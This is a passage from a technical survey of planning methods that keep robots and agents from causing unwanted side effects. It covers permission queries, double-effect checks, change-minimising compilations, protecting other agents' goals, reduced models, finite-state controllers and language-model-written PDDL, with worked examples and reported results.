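|---|---|---|---|
| carpet and door | only door and box allowed | door and box | −4 − (−7) = 3 |
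| carpet and box | only door and box allowed | door and box | −4 − (−10) = 6 |
| door and box | only carpet allowed | carpet and either other feature | −2 − (−10) = 8 |

The robot should therefore ask about the carpet and the door. Asking about the box but not the door is of little use, because permission to move the box does not open a route by itself.

Checking every question would take too long in larger problems, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the robot can ignore many of them. In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, their algorithm always found a question with the smallest possible maximum regret. They also consider "revertible" features, which the robot may change if it changes them back before the end, much as restore allows.

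### When the robot knows no safe policy

The regret calculation requires a safe policy to improve on. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deal with a robot that doesn't have one. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. It has an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible.

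Suppose there are two routes to the switch. The upper one dirties carpets 1 and 2, and the lower one dirties carpets 1 and 3. The robot makes two lists:

- The features that each route changes: {1, 2} and {1, 3}. If every set on this list contains a locked feature, no safe policy exists.
- The smallest sets of features that would block every route if they were locked: {1} and {2, 3}. If every set on this list contains a free feature, a safe policy exists.

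Both tests are set-cover problems, in which one looks for items that together include at least one member of every set on a list. The robot scores each feature by the share of sets that it expects an answer to cover, and adds the scores from the two lists. If carpet 1 has a 50 per cent chance of being free and the others 60 per cent, carpet 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Carpets 2 and 3 score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about carpet 1 first. If the answer is no, it needs no more questions. On average this order takes 1.7 questions, compared with 2.24 if the robot starts with the carpets most likely to be free.

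Zhang and colleagues' shortcut for finding the blocking sets can miss them, because it accepts only sets that share exactly one feature with each route. If three routes dirty carpets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, locking any two carpets blocks all three routes, yet no set meets this requirement. The second list would then be empty, and the robot would conclude, without asking anything, that a safe policy exists. Checking for a safe policy after each answer, as Zhang and colleagues do in their larger experiments, is safer.

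If no safe policy exists, the robot stops and tells the person that it can't achieve the goal safely. The person can then change the task or reconsider a refusal.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Some moral philosophers think it matters whether a harm is a means to someone's goal or only a side effect. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, distinguish the two by deleting the harmful effect from one or more of the plan's actions and running the plan again. The harm was a means to the goal if some such deletion makes a goal fact false at the end, and a side effect otherwise.

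They apply the test to two well-known dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. If we delete that person's death from the model, the five still survive, so the death is a side effect. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. If we delete the effect "man dead on the track", nothing stops the trolley and the five die, so his death is a means of saving them.

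The second verdict depends on how the modeller describes the harm. "Dead on the track" combines the man's death with his position. If the model used separate fluents for the two, deleting only his death would leave him in the trolley's path, and the test would classify his death as a side effect.

The program has to try combinations of deletions because several actions can contribute to the same result. For example, a plan might light a candle and switch on a lamp to make an object visible. If the program deletes the light from only one of these actions, the object is still visible. It has to delete the light from both to show that lighting the room was a means to the goal.

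Lindner and colleagues build this test into the principle of double effect, which permits a plan if it meets five conditions:

1. None of its actions is bad in itself.
2. At least one goal fact is good.
3. No goal fact is bad.
4. No harm in the final state is a means to the goal.
5. The good in the final state outweighs the bad.

This principle gives the rug little protection. The box would still reach L2 if pushing it didn't dirty the rug, so the dirty rug is a side effect, and the principle permits it if moving the box is worth more than keeping the rug clean. Their stricter do-no-harm principle forbids a plan that ends with a harm if leaving out some of the plan's actions would have prevented that harm. Unlike dont-disturb, it allows temporary harm, so the robot may dirty the rug and then vacuum it.

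They also worked out how hard it is to check a finished plan against each principle:

| Principle | Complexity of checking a plan |
|---|---|
| No action is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Do no harm | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete |
| Prevent any avoidable harm, as in Asimov's law | PSPACE-complete |
| Reach the best possible final state | PSPACE-complete |

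For the co-NP-complete principles, one combination of deletions is enough to show that a plan fails, but a program may have to try exponentially many to show that the plan passes. Checking the PSPACE-complete principles is as hard as planning, because they compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done. Weld and Etzioni's checks take much less computation because they compare the plan's results only with the initial state, but they can't show whether the goal requires a harm.

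### Who decides what to protect

The main objection to all these methods is that someone must decide in advance what the agent may not change. Zhang and colleagues point out that users often lack "the time, patience, or foresight" to do this for every relevant feature, and may wrongly expect the agent to have common sense about cats and vases. The moral principles have the same problem, because someone has to assign a value to every fact that matters.

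The list of constraints can be short. Weld and Etzioni's constraints contain variables, so one constraint protects every file on the disk, and it applies to every goal. Gerevini and Long let a modeller put safety conditions in the domain description, where every later problem can use them. But both methods still depend on someone thinking of the things to protect, such as files or rugs. Weld and Etzioni asked whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm and did not claim to have settled the question.

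Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that a program could derive avoid conditions by analysing the domain for dangerous states. That might work for a robot that could fall down the stairs, but the program would still need a definition of danger, and people differ on whether a dirty rug is a problem.

Locking unknown features is a better reply, because a forgotten rug is then safe by default. The person must instead list what the robot may change, and the robot's questions keep that list short. The person still has to understand the features, and the robot's model must contain them. Zhang and colleagues also assume that permission to change one feature reveals nothing about the others, so a robot in a house with forty similar carpets might have to ask about many of them separately.

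Locking features also doesn't help the robot choose between imperfect plans. If every route to the switch dirties at least one locked carpet, a route that dirties one is just as forbidden as a route that dirties ten.

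## Choosing the plan that changes least

A planner that counts changes instead of forbidding them can choose a route that dirties one carpet over a route that dirties ten. This approach assumes that people would rather leave unchanged whatever the goal doesn't mention. Some of it may have to change, so the planner searches for the plan that changes the least.

Choosing the plan that changes least suits cases where the model predicts an effect that the goal doesn't mention, as when push(L1, R) deletes rug-clean and the goal is still {box-at(L2)}. In their position paper on learned models, Klassen and colleagues give several reasons to expect more goals like this. Someone who didn't build the model may misunderstand a fluent, for example by not knowing how small something must be to count as "small". Untrained users may also expect a planner to fill the gaps with common sense, as another person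 would.

### Counting changed facts

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues define a fluent side effect as a fact that a plan makes true or false without the goal asking for it. If I is the initial state, G the goal and S the state in which the plan ends, the number of fluent side effects is

|S \ (I ∪ G)| + |I \ S|

The first term counts the facts that became true although the goal didn't require them, and the second counts the facts that became false. In the box example, the two routes compare as follows:

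| Fact | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| robot-at(L1) became false | 1 | 1 |
| robot-at(L2) became true | 1 | 1 |
| box-at(L1) became false | 1 | 1 |
| rug-clean became false | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

The box's departure from L1 counts as a side effect, even though the box can't get to L2 without leaving L1. This doesn't affect the choice of plan, because it adds the same amount to every plan's total.

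A plan is fluent-preserving if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects. The detour around the rug is fluent-preserving if the robot can only push. If the robot can also drive by itself, it should push the box around the rug and then drive back to L1, which leaves only one side effect. If it has a vacuum cleaner, it may cross the rug and clean it afterwards, because only side effects in the final state count.

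Weld and Etzioni's restore constraint also applies only to the final state, but their two-phase planner can leave side effects that another plan would have avoided. Comparing all plans prevents this, but requires the optimisation that Weld and Etzioni wanted to avoid.

### Turning the count into costs

Many planners can find the lowest-cost plan when each action has a cost, so Klassen and colleagues compile the problem of changing few facts into a problem of keeping costs low. They adapt a method for soft goals from *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009). A soft goal is a fact that has value if it is true at the end of a plan, but that the plan may leave false. A plan's utility is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions.

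For each soft goal p, Keyder and Geffner add a new compulsory goal and two actions that can achieve it:

- collect(p) costs nothing and requires p to be true.
- forgo(p) costs as much as p is worth and requires p to be false.

The planner can use these actions only after a special action called "end", and the original actions only before it. It therefore can't alter p once the accounting has begun. The cost of a compiled plan is the cost of its original actions plus the worth of every soft goal it misses, which works out as

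compiled cost = total worth of all soft goals − utility

The total worth of the soft goals is constant, so the compiled plan with the lowest cost has the highest utility. Suppose two soft goals are worth 10 and 4. A plan that costs 6 and achieves both has a utility of 8 and a compiled cost of 6. A plan that costs 1 and achieves only the first has a utility of 9 and a compiled cost of 1 + 4 = 5, so it is better on both measures.

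Planners built for soft goals were unnecessary, at least on the problems Keyder and Geffner tried. The best specialised planner that guarantees optimal plans solved 71 of 180 problems from the 2008 planning competition, while an ordinary optimal planner solved 78 of the compiled versions.

To find a fluent-preserving plan, Klassen and colleagues treat the initial truth value of every fact outside the goal as a soft goal worth 1. Their compilation has five steps:

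1. Add a fluent called "ended", which is false at the start, and let the original actions take place only while it is false.
2. Add an action called "end", which requires the original goal and makes "ended" true.
3. For each fluent f outside the goal, add two check actions. Both require "ended" and make a new fluent, noted(f), true. One requires f to have its initial value and costs 0. The other requires f to have changed and costs 1.
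4. Replace the goal with "ended" and noted(f) for every such f.
5. Set the cost of all other actions to 0.

For the rug, the check actions are:

```
kept(rug-clean)       cost 0
  precondition:  ended, rug-clean
  add:           noted(rug-clean)

changed(rug-clean)    cost 1
  precondition:  ended, not rug-clean
  add:           noted(rug-clean)
```

After the direct route, rug-clean is false, so the planner has to use changed(rug-clean). Including the cost of three other changed facts, the plan's total cost is 4, compared with 3 for the detour.

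Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, prove that the compilation always works. In any plan for the compiled problem, the actions before "end" form a plan for the original problem, and an optimal plan has a penalty of exactly one for each fact those actions changed. Conversely, adding "end" and the right checks to any plan for the original problem gives a plan for the compiled one. An optimal compiled plan therefore contains an original plan with the fewest side effects.

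Fixing the order of the checks makes a large difference in practice. Without a fixed order, ten checks can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways, all with the same cost, and a planner may waste its time on these. Keyder and Geffner prevent this by choosing an arbitrary order and making each check require the one before it, and Klassen and colleagues do the same.

### Effects on what other agents can do

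Counting changed facts doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A robot that finishes a job with the screwdriver still in its gripper has changed very little, but the next person who needs the screwdriver can't work. Klassen and colleagues argue that an important class of negative side effects is those that stop others from doing what they could have done before.

One example is a robot truck that leaks oil and has to reach a factory by crossing a grid that it shares with a beaver and a raccoon. Every cell the truck touches becomes contaminated, and the animals can't enter contaminated cells. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells.

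Klassen and colleagues define two kinds of side effect for such cases:

- A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal from the initial state but can't reach it from the final state.
- A plan has a policy side effect if another agent's existing way of reaching a goal would have worked from the initial state but doesn't work from the final state.

If the truck drives straight to the factory, oil cuts the animals off from all three destinations, which makes three goal side effects. If the truck instead cleans some of the cells as it goes, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, so the only goal side effect is that the beaver can't reach the wood. This plan still upsets two existing plans, the beaver's plan for reaching the wood and the raccoon's plan, because the raccoon can't follow the path it had planned.

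A plan can block one policy for reaching a goal and still leave the goal reachable by another, but blocking the goal itself blocks every policy for reaching it. If a plan preserves other agents' policies, they don't have to plan again.

Each goal can have a weight, and a plan's score is the total weight of the goals it blocks. The weights may be probabilities. Suppose the next animal to move will be the beaver heading for the tree (probability 0.5), the beaver heading for the wood (0.3) or the raccoon (0.2). A plan that blocks only the wood scores 0.3, which is the chance that it gets in the next animal's way. Weights can also express how important it is to leave an option open, even if nobody is likely to use it.

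The compilation for policies resembles the one for facts. Suppose the raccoon's plan has four steps. For each point in the plan, the program uses regression to work out what must be true for the remaining steps to succeed. This gives five conditions, including the goal itself, and the truck's planner can check each one without penalty. If one of them is true when the truck finishes, the raccoon can join its plan at the corresponding point. Otherwise, the truck's plan incurs a penalty equal to the weight of the raccoon's goal.

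Goals are harder, because the planner has to find out whether another agent can reach them. When the truck arrives at the factory, a "clone" action stores a copy of every fact. A "reset" action then restores that copy and gives the turn to one of the animals, and the planner looks for a plan using that animal's actions. If it finds one, it adds no penalty. If not, it adds the goal's weight as a penalty, resets the state and moves on to the next goal. All this happens inside the planner, and in the world the truck carries out only its actions before the clone.

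### What happened in the tests

Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on the truck problem and on versions of three standard planning domains, in which the agents are aircraft, painting robots and warehouse hoists. They listed some plans and goals that other agents might have and counted how many of these each method blocked. Over the ten distinct problems, the totals are:

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Plans blocked, out of 52 | Goals blocked, out of 27 |
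|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Facts changed | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Plans blocked | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Goals blocked | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Minimising the number of changed facts reduced it by about a third but helped the other agents much less. In the truck problem, the number fell from 17 to 13, but the truck still blocked all three goals.

Preserving fluents made things worse in one of the painting problems. The ordinary plan changed six facts and blocked no goals, while the fluent-preserving plan changed two facts and blocked one goal. In this domain no robot can stand on a painted tile, so paint and other robots can easily cut a robot off from part of the floor. Moving a robot changes the same number of facts whether it ends up in a corner or in the only gap, so a plan with fewer changes can still leave something in a worse place, which is probably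 what happened here.

Counting facts did help in other cases. In one warehouse problem, it reduced the number of blocked goals from two to none. Klassen and colleagues say such improvements may be anecdotal, which seems right given that there were only ten small problems.

The methods are also slower than ordinary planning, which took half a second or less on every problem. On the painting problem just described, minimising changed facts took 16.9 seconds, minimising blocked plans took 9.2 seconds and minimising blocked goals took 56.4 seconds, plus two or three seconds for each compilation. The last figure isn't strictly comparable with the others because the compilation for goals uses conditional effects, which required a different planner.

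Irrelevant objects add a lot to these times. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of objects in a warehouse problem without changing the task, the time needed to minimise changed facts rose from 7 to 163.5 seconds. A real kitchen contains far more irrelevant objects than this warehouse problem.

Protecting goals also has limits. The planner checks each goal separately, from the state the acting agent leaves behind. If two people each need a screw and the robot leaves only one, the planner counts neither goal as blocked, because either person could still finish if they went first. Klassen and colleagues call their approach "somewhat myopic" because it doesn't consider sequences of goals. They also warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list might disrupt goals that aren't on it, and that someone could use the same techniques to obstruct other agents on purpose.

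### Weighing disruption against cost

The compilation for fluent side effects gives the original actions no cost, so a detour of three pushes is as good as a detour of three hundred. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, object to this and minimise the cost of the plan and the amount of change together. They measure the disruption of a plan π by the symmetric difference between the initial state I and the final state S, which is the set of facts that are true in one but not in the other:

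D(π) = |I △ S|

This equals the number of fluent side effects plus the number of goal facts that were false at the start. The second number is the same for every plan, so both measures rank plans in the same order.

In their example, a truck at C has to take a green package from C to A and a blue package from B to C. It can fetch the blue package first and finish at A, or deliver the green package first and finish at C. Both plans have the same number of actions. If the truck finishes at A, it and both packages have moved, which makes six changes, because each has left one place and arrived at another. If the truck finishes at C, only the packages have moved, which makes four changes. Finishing at C may be useful if C is the depot.

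Minimising disruption never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, whereas adding facts to the goal can. One could add the truck's location to the goal in this example, but in a larger problem nobody can tell in advance which facts it is possible to keep, and if the goal demands too many of them, the planner will find no plan.

Pozanco and colleagues give two compilations, both with a weight ω for the cost of each change. The lazy compilation follows Keyder and Geffner and checks every fact after the plan has reached the goal. It measures disruption exactly but gives the planner no running total during the search.

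The eager compilation adds no new actions. It raises the cost of each existing action a instead:

new cost = c(a) + ω × |(Add(a) \ I) ∪ (Del(a) ∩ I)|

The eager compilation adds a penalty of 1 whenever an action adds a fact that was initially false or deletes one that was initially true. This can overstate the disruption. Suppose A and B are initially true, and C and D are false. One action deletes A and B and adds C, and the next deletes A, restores B and adds D. The true disruption is 3, because A is now false and C and D are now true. The eager compilation gives a penalty of 3 for the first action and 2 for the second, for a total of 5. It counts the deletion of A twice and does not remove the penalty for deleting B when B is restored.

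The error matters in the box example, because the eager compilation also charges for every spot that the robot and the box pass through:

| Route | Pushes | True disruption | Eager count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, over the rug | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Detour | 3 | 4 | 8 |

With the lazy compilation, the direct route costs 2 + 5ω and the detour 3 + 4ω, so the planner goes round the rug if ω is greater than 1. With the eager compilation, the costs are 2 + 7ω and 3 + 8ω, so the planner crosses the rug whatever the value of ω.

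Pozanco and colleagues tested both compilations on 1,847 standard problems from 66 domains, with a limit of 30 minutes each. An ordinary optimal planner solved 948 of the original problems. The table compares the disruption of its plans with that of the plans from each compilation:

| Compilation | Weight ω | Problems solved | Less disruption | More disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.001 | 884 | 109 of 869 | 7 |
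| Eager | 1 | 893 | 120 of 867 | 11 |
| Eager | 1,000 | 863 | 154 of 828 | 11 |
| Lazy | 0.001 | 138 | 14 of 138 | 0 |
| Lazy | 1 | 123 | 43 of 123 | 0 |
| Lazy | 1,000 | 123 | 46 of 123 | 0 |

The eager compilation solved nearly as many problems as ordinary planning and reduced disruption in 13 to 19 per cent of them. The lazy compilation reduced disruption in up to 37 per cent and never increased it, but it could solve only 123 easy problems, more than half of them from two domains. On the problems that every method solved, the lazy compilation could take between ten and 100,000 times as long as ordinary planning.

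Fixing the order of the checks may avoid part of this slowness. Pozanco and colleagues define the lazy compilation so that the checks can come in any order. When another team got poor results with an early version of Keyder and Geffner's method, Keyder and Geffner partly blamed the lack of a fixed order.

A satellite problem shows how a planner can reduce disruption when it has more than one plan to choose from. The lowest-cost plan cost 9 and changed eight facts. With a weight of 1,000, the lazy compilation found a plan that cost 12 and changed three. Some other settings reduced disruption without increasing the cost.

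In most of the problems, however, the lowest-cost plan already caused as little disruption as the plans from the compilations. This doesn't show that ordinary planners usually avoid side effects. Klassen and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks assume complete goals and were never meant to expose safety problems. Few of them contain anything like a rug on the shortest route. They call for benchmarks that include such hazards, like those that already exist for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

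### Does such a planner resist all change?

Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for the distance between the present state and the initial state, but called this a "very naive approach". They objected that the agent would resist changes from any source, including natural processes and other agents' actions. For example, a robot penalised for any change to a kitchen would have a reason to stop people from making tea there.

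Klassen and colleagues reply that this naivety matters less in classical planning, which assumes that only the robot's actions change anything, so there are no other changes for the robot to resist. Their work on other agents keeps this assumption by letting those agents act only after the first agent has finished.

The reply is correct for a single plan in a room that nothing else changes, but few real rooms are like that. Suppose someone puts a cup on the table while the robot is working, and the robot then has to make a new plan. If it still compares the outcome with the original state, it has a reason to remove the cup. If it compares the outcome with the state at the time of replanning, it will leave the cup alone, but it will also treat any damage it has already done, such as a rug it dirtied ten minutes ago, as part of the state to preserve.

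Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In classical planning, this is the same as comparing it with the initial state, because the world changes only when the agent acts. In other settings, the comparison separates the agent's effects from everyone else's, but "doing nothing" can be hard to define. For example, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box isn't passive in any useful sense. Reinforcement learning researchers have since tried many such baselines, along with penalties for losing the ability to reach states or earn other rewards.

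### Which facts exist and how much each one counts

As Fodor's fridgeon example showed, the number of facts that change depends on the modeller's choice of fluents. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can count as constant or as constantly changing depending on how the state describes it. Similarly, dirtying a whole rug counts as one change if the model has a single fluent for the rug, but as twenty if it has one for each of twenty squares.

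Weighting all facts equally leads to bad choices even when the vocabulary is sensible. Breaking a vase may change only one fact, that the vase is intact. Moving a chair changes two, because the chair is no longer in its old place and is now in a new one. A planner that has to do one or the other, and can't put the chair back, will break the vase because that changes fewer facts.

Klassen and colleagues note that a modeller can give the vase more weight. Pozanco and colleagues would like users to set such weights directly, or a program to infer them from plans that users provide. The soft-goal compilation already accepts any positive weight. Keyder and Geffner extend it to penalties on combinations of facts, so a modeller can penalise blocking both doors of a room much more than blocking either one. But someone then has to think of the vases and doors, which minimising change was supposed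 to make unnecessary.

Counting blocked goals is less sensitive to the vocabulary, since dividing the rug into twenty squares doesn't affect whether the beaver can reach the tree. But this measure ignores losses that don't stop anyone from reaching a listed goal. If no goal on the list involves the vase, the robot can break it without penalty. For a planner in a shared workplace, protecting goals still seems the better choice, because people there can usually list the jobs that others need to do. In a home, where much of what people value has no particular use, counting changes with a few well-chosen weights may work better.

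Neither measure helps if the model has no fluent for the vase. Models learned from data may have much larger vocabularies than handmade ones, so they may reveal side effects that nobody thought to mention. Klassen and colleagues caution that this requires learning algorithms that learn more than the facts needed for typical goals.

Even a detailed model of a room usually leaves out what people believe about it. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies changes to the knowledge or beliefs of others that an agent's objective did not specify. In the paper's simulated kitchen, a robot cooks with utensils and dishes from two cupboards and then, to save time, puts everything away in one of them. A person who looks only in the usual cupboard can't find the dishes. When the robot's reward also reflected how well the person would do afterwards, given what the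 person had seen, the robot took four extra steps to put each thing back in its old place. True beliefs can also do harm. In another test, the person saw food through an open cupboard door and ate it without knowing that it had expired. *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, by Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, adds soft goals about beliefs to planning, for example that every agent should believe what is true. In one puzzle with eight agents, this lengthened the plan from 7 actions to 32 and satisfied 60 of the soft goals, when no plan could satisfy more than 64.

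## Side effects that the agent's model leaves out

A planner that forbids or counts changes relies on its model's predictions, so it can't protect a rug that the model describes wrongly or leaves out. Saisubramanian and colleagues concentrate on this case, defining a negative side effect as an undesired effect of an agent's actions that its model doesn't include. Their formal definition therefore has to refer to something outside the model.

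### Defining an effect the agent cannot predict

The definition starts from a trajectory, a finite sequence of states and actions, ζ = (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ). For each trajectory and each environment E, a function N gives the probability that a negative side effect occurs:

0 ≤ N(ζ, E) ≤ 1

This function describes the world, and the agent may know nothing about it. In the box example, N is 1 for the direct route in a room with a rug and 0 for the same two pushes over a bare floor, but the agent's model can be identical in both rooms. If several kinds of side effect are possible, such as dirtying a rug and scratching a wall, each has its own function.

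A separate function, R(ζ, E), gives the penalty, which depends on how much the user tolerates. Two people with identical rugs have the same N but may set very different penalties. The penalty therefore has to come from the people affected, whereas anyone can estimate N by watching what the robot does to the rug.

A side effect is Markovian if it appears immediately after a single action in a single state, so that the trajectory in the formula has only one step. A state in which an action has such an effect is called susceptible. The robot is in a susceptible state when the box is at L1, because pushing the box onto R dirties the rug at once.

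A non-Markovian side effect depends on a sequence of actions rather than any single one. For example, the owner might not mind one crossing but might object to the worn track that appears after fifty.

An effect's kind depends partly on what the state records. If the state included the number of crossings so far, the robot could predict the track from the current state and its next action. Conversely, leaving out a feature can make a simple effect look erratic. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested robots that learn penalties from feedback. The robots avoided side effects less well when the learning program's input included only whether the robot was pushing the box, and not what kind of floor it was on.

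Suppose each push on a rug has a penalty of 5 and a third of the pushes in the training data were on rugs. A program that cannot tell rugs from other floors will predict the average penalty, about 1.7, for every push. That adds 3.3 to the direct route, which has two pushes, and 5 to the detour, which has three, so the robot has even more reason to take the direct route across the rug.

### How details go missing

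Designers leave many details out of an agent's model because the task doesn't seem to need them. Someone building a self-driving car to obey traffic rules and arrive quickly has little reason to model the water in a puddle. The best policy under that model is then to drive through the puddle at full speed, which soaks people on the pavement.

Other gaps appear when a system moves to a new setting. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust and sucked it in, a problem that emerged only after the company began selling the machines in Asia. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for seagulls that would not move. The cars' objective was correct, but their model did not include the fact that edging forward startles the birds until the programmers added it.

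Unknown preferences and the ramification and qualification problems leave further gaps in the model. Designers also sometimes remove details they know about to make planning faster.

### Dropping outcomes to save time

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, studied side effects that arise when an agent plans with a simplified model. Planning with a large Markov decision process is slow because each action may have many outcomes, and the policy has to cover all of them. A reduced model keeps only some of the outcomes and rescales their probabilities. The simplest version keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, which makes the model deterministic.

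A robot on a pavement beside a street has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action leaves out the slide at both speeds, so going fast appears to have no disadvantage. If the robot does slide, its policy contains no action for being in the street, so it has to stop and plan again while cars approach. In other cases the goal may be unreachable from the new state, and planning again doesn't help.

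Let Out′(s, a) be the outcomes that the reduced model M′ keeps for action a in state s, and let D(s′) be true if a person has judged s′ unsafe for replanning. The side effects of the reduced model are then the states

NSE(M′) = {s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0, D(s′) is true and s′ ∉ Out′(s, a)}

In words, they are the unsafe states that can really follow an action but that the reduced model dropped.

"Side effect" has an unusual meaning here, because the harm comes from simplifying the model. The designer has a full model that includes the slide, and planning with that model would remove every side effect of this kind. This remedy isn't available for the rug, because nobody has a full model that includes it.

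Using the full model everywhere would give up the time saved. Using it only in unsafe states would be too late, since the robot would already be in the street. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use it in the states that lead to unsafe ones:

1. A person lists features that make a state unsafe for replanning.
2. The program generates small sample problems by taking short random walks through the large one. It solves them and estimates how likely each state is to lead to an unsafe one.
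3. Where this probability is at least 0.25, the model keeps every outcome of each action. Elsewhere it keeps only the most likely one.

They call the result a 0/1 reduced model. A robot that takes three fast steps beside the street has a 27 per cent chance of sliding at least once, which is above the 25 per cent threshold for using full detail. At low speed, it would take fifteen steps to pass that threshold.

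They tested the method on charging an electric car, driving round a racetrack and sailing in changing wind. In the charging problems, which used data from a university campus, an unsafe state was one from which the car could no longer reach the owner's required charge before departure. The table gives the average number of unsafe states that the agent entered without a planned action, over 100 trials:

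| Domain | Most likely outcome only | Two outcomes per action | 0/1 reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging, four reward settings | 11.9 to 19.9 | 6.6 to 12.1 | 0 |
| Racetrack, six problems | 20.8 to 28.0 | 0 to 16.3 | 0 to 17.0 |
| Sailing, six problems | 9.6 to 52.9 | 11.6 to 33.2 | 0 to 13.3 |

The 0/1 model also kept costs closer to the optimum, at most 17 per cent above it, compared with up to 88 per cent when planning with only the most likely outcome. It cut planning time by more than 70 per cent on the racetrack and sailing problems but by only 21 to 46 per cent on car charging. On one racetrack problem, keeping two outcomes per action was safer, with 11.6 unsafe states compared with 17.0 for the 0/1 model, so estimates from small samples can miss dangers. The method also can't guard against a state that nobody listed as unsafe.

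### Harm that builds up over many actions

Penalties attached to single actions can't represent side effects that depend on repetition, such as when one crossing of a rug is fine but the fiftieth is not. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose owner tolerates an occasional fast drive through a puddle but not a habit of doing so. The paper treats the side effect as mild if the car drives fast through puddles for more than a quarter of its route with no pedestrians nearby, and as severe if it ever drives fast through a puddle beside pedestrians.

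One could add counters to the car's state. Calculating the exact share of steps that are fast puddle crossings would require counting both the steps and the crossings. For routes of up to 30 steps, this could multiply the number of states by 496.

A finite-state controller is a cheaper form of memory. It has a small number of nodes and occupies one at a time. In the driving example it works as follows:

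1. After each move, a labelling function reduces what happened to four true-or-false facts: whether there was a puddle with pedestrians, whether there was a puddle without them, whether the car was going fast and whether it has reached its goal.
2. The controller moves to another node, with probabilities that depend on its current node and these facts.
3. At the end of the route, it outputs a category: no side effect, mild or severe.

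The controller learns from complete routes, each of which a person has labelled with one of the three categories. The labels don't show which nodes the controller should have passed through, so the program uses expectation-maximisation, a standard method for learning with hidden variables. It estimates the likely sequence of nodes under the current probabilities, adjusts the probabilities to fit, and repeats.

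For planning, the program combines the state s of the car with the node u of the controller:

P(u′, s′ | u, s, a) = T(s, a, s′) × δ(u′ | u, L(s, a, s′))

Here L is the labelling function, and δ gives the probability of moving to each node. A seven-node controller multiplies the number of states by only seven. The planner then uses linear programming to find the policy that best meets the primary objective while keeping the expected frequency of each category below a limit and the loss on the task within the slack.

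In the driving domain, a controller with four nodes classified 67 per cent of unseen routes correctly, and one with seven nodes, trained on 300 routes, classified 89 per cent correctly. Some errors are unavoidable because seven nodes cannot track an exact share over arbitrarily long routes. In a box-pushing domain, where severity depended on how much of the rug the robot had dirtied, an eight-node controller reached 91 per cent accuracy after only 75 training examples.

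Srivastava and colleagues then simulated the resulting policies 10,000 times. The car caused a severe side effect in every run when its policy ignored side effects, but in none with the controller and a slack of 15 per cent. For the box-pushing robot, the share of runs with severe side effects fell from 95 per cent to zero, but this required a slack of 20 per cent because the planner found no solution at 15.

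An earlier method based on penalties for single actions still caused side effects in at least 94 per cent of runs. This comparison exaggerates the value of memory, however, because the earlier method did just as badly on most of the Markovian side effects, where no memory is needed. It failed partly because it divides the slack into tiny allowances for each state, so it could never take a precaution that uses much of the slack at once, such as wrapping the box.

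A car that never drove fast through a puddle would also score zero, so the results don't show that the car learned to use the freedom its owner allows. The method can learn how often is too often, but it depends on a labelling function that already includes puddles and pedestrians, so someone still has to suspect that puddles matter.

### Planning models written by language models

Many researchers now use a language model to translate an English description into PDDL, then give the result to a conventional planner. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two ways the result can pass the syntax check and still be wrong. The planner may find no plan, or it may find a plan for something other than the intended task.

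An omission from the model is relatively easy to catch when it blocks the task. *UniDomain* (2025), which learns planning models from robot demonstrations, reports that 39 per cent of its failed models lacked a critical action. A repair loop tested each model, and it found and corrected every such failure.

Missing goals and orderings are harder to notice because they make a problem easier to solve. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 600 tasks with 5 to 100 steps each, where some steps had to finish before others could start. Four language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, wrote each task in PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL that handles durations. On average, the models included the right number of actions in 99 per cent of files, but only 10 per cent of the required orderings and 1 per cent of the required goal conditions.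 At least one required goal condition was missing from 99.5 per cent of the files.

PDDL makes such omissions easy. For step 2 to come before step 4, step 2 must add a fact such as "step 2 is done", step 4 must require that fact, and the goal must include the completion of step 4. If the goal leaves out step 4, the planner may skip it and still report success. The total time was correct for 45 per cent of the tasks, but only 5 per cent of the plans were fully correct.

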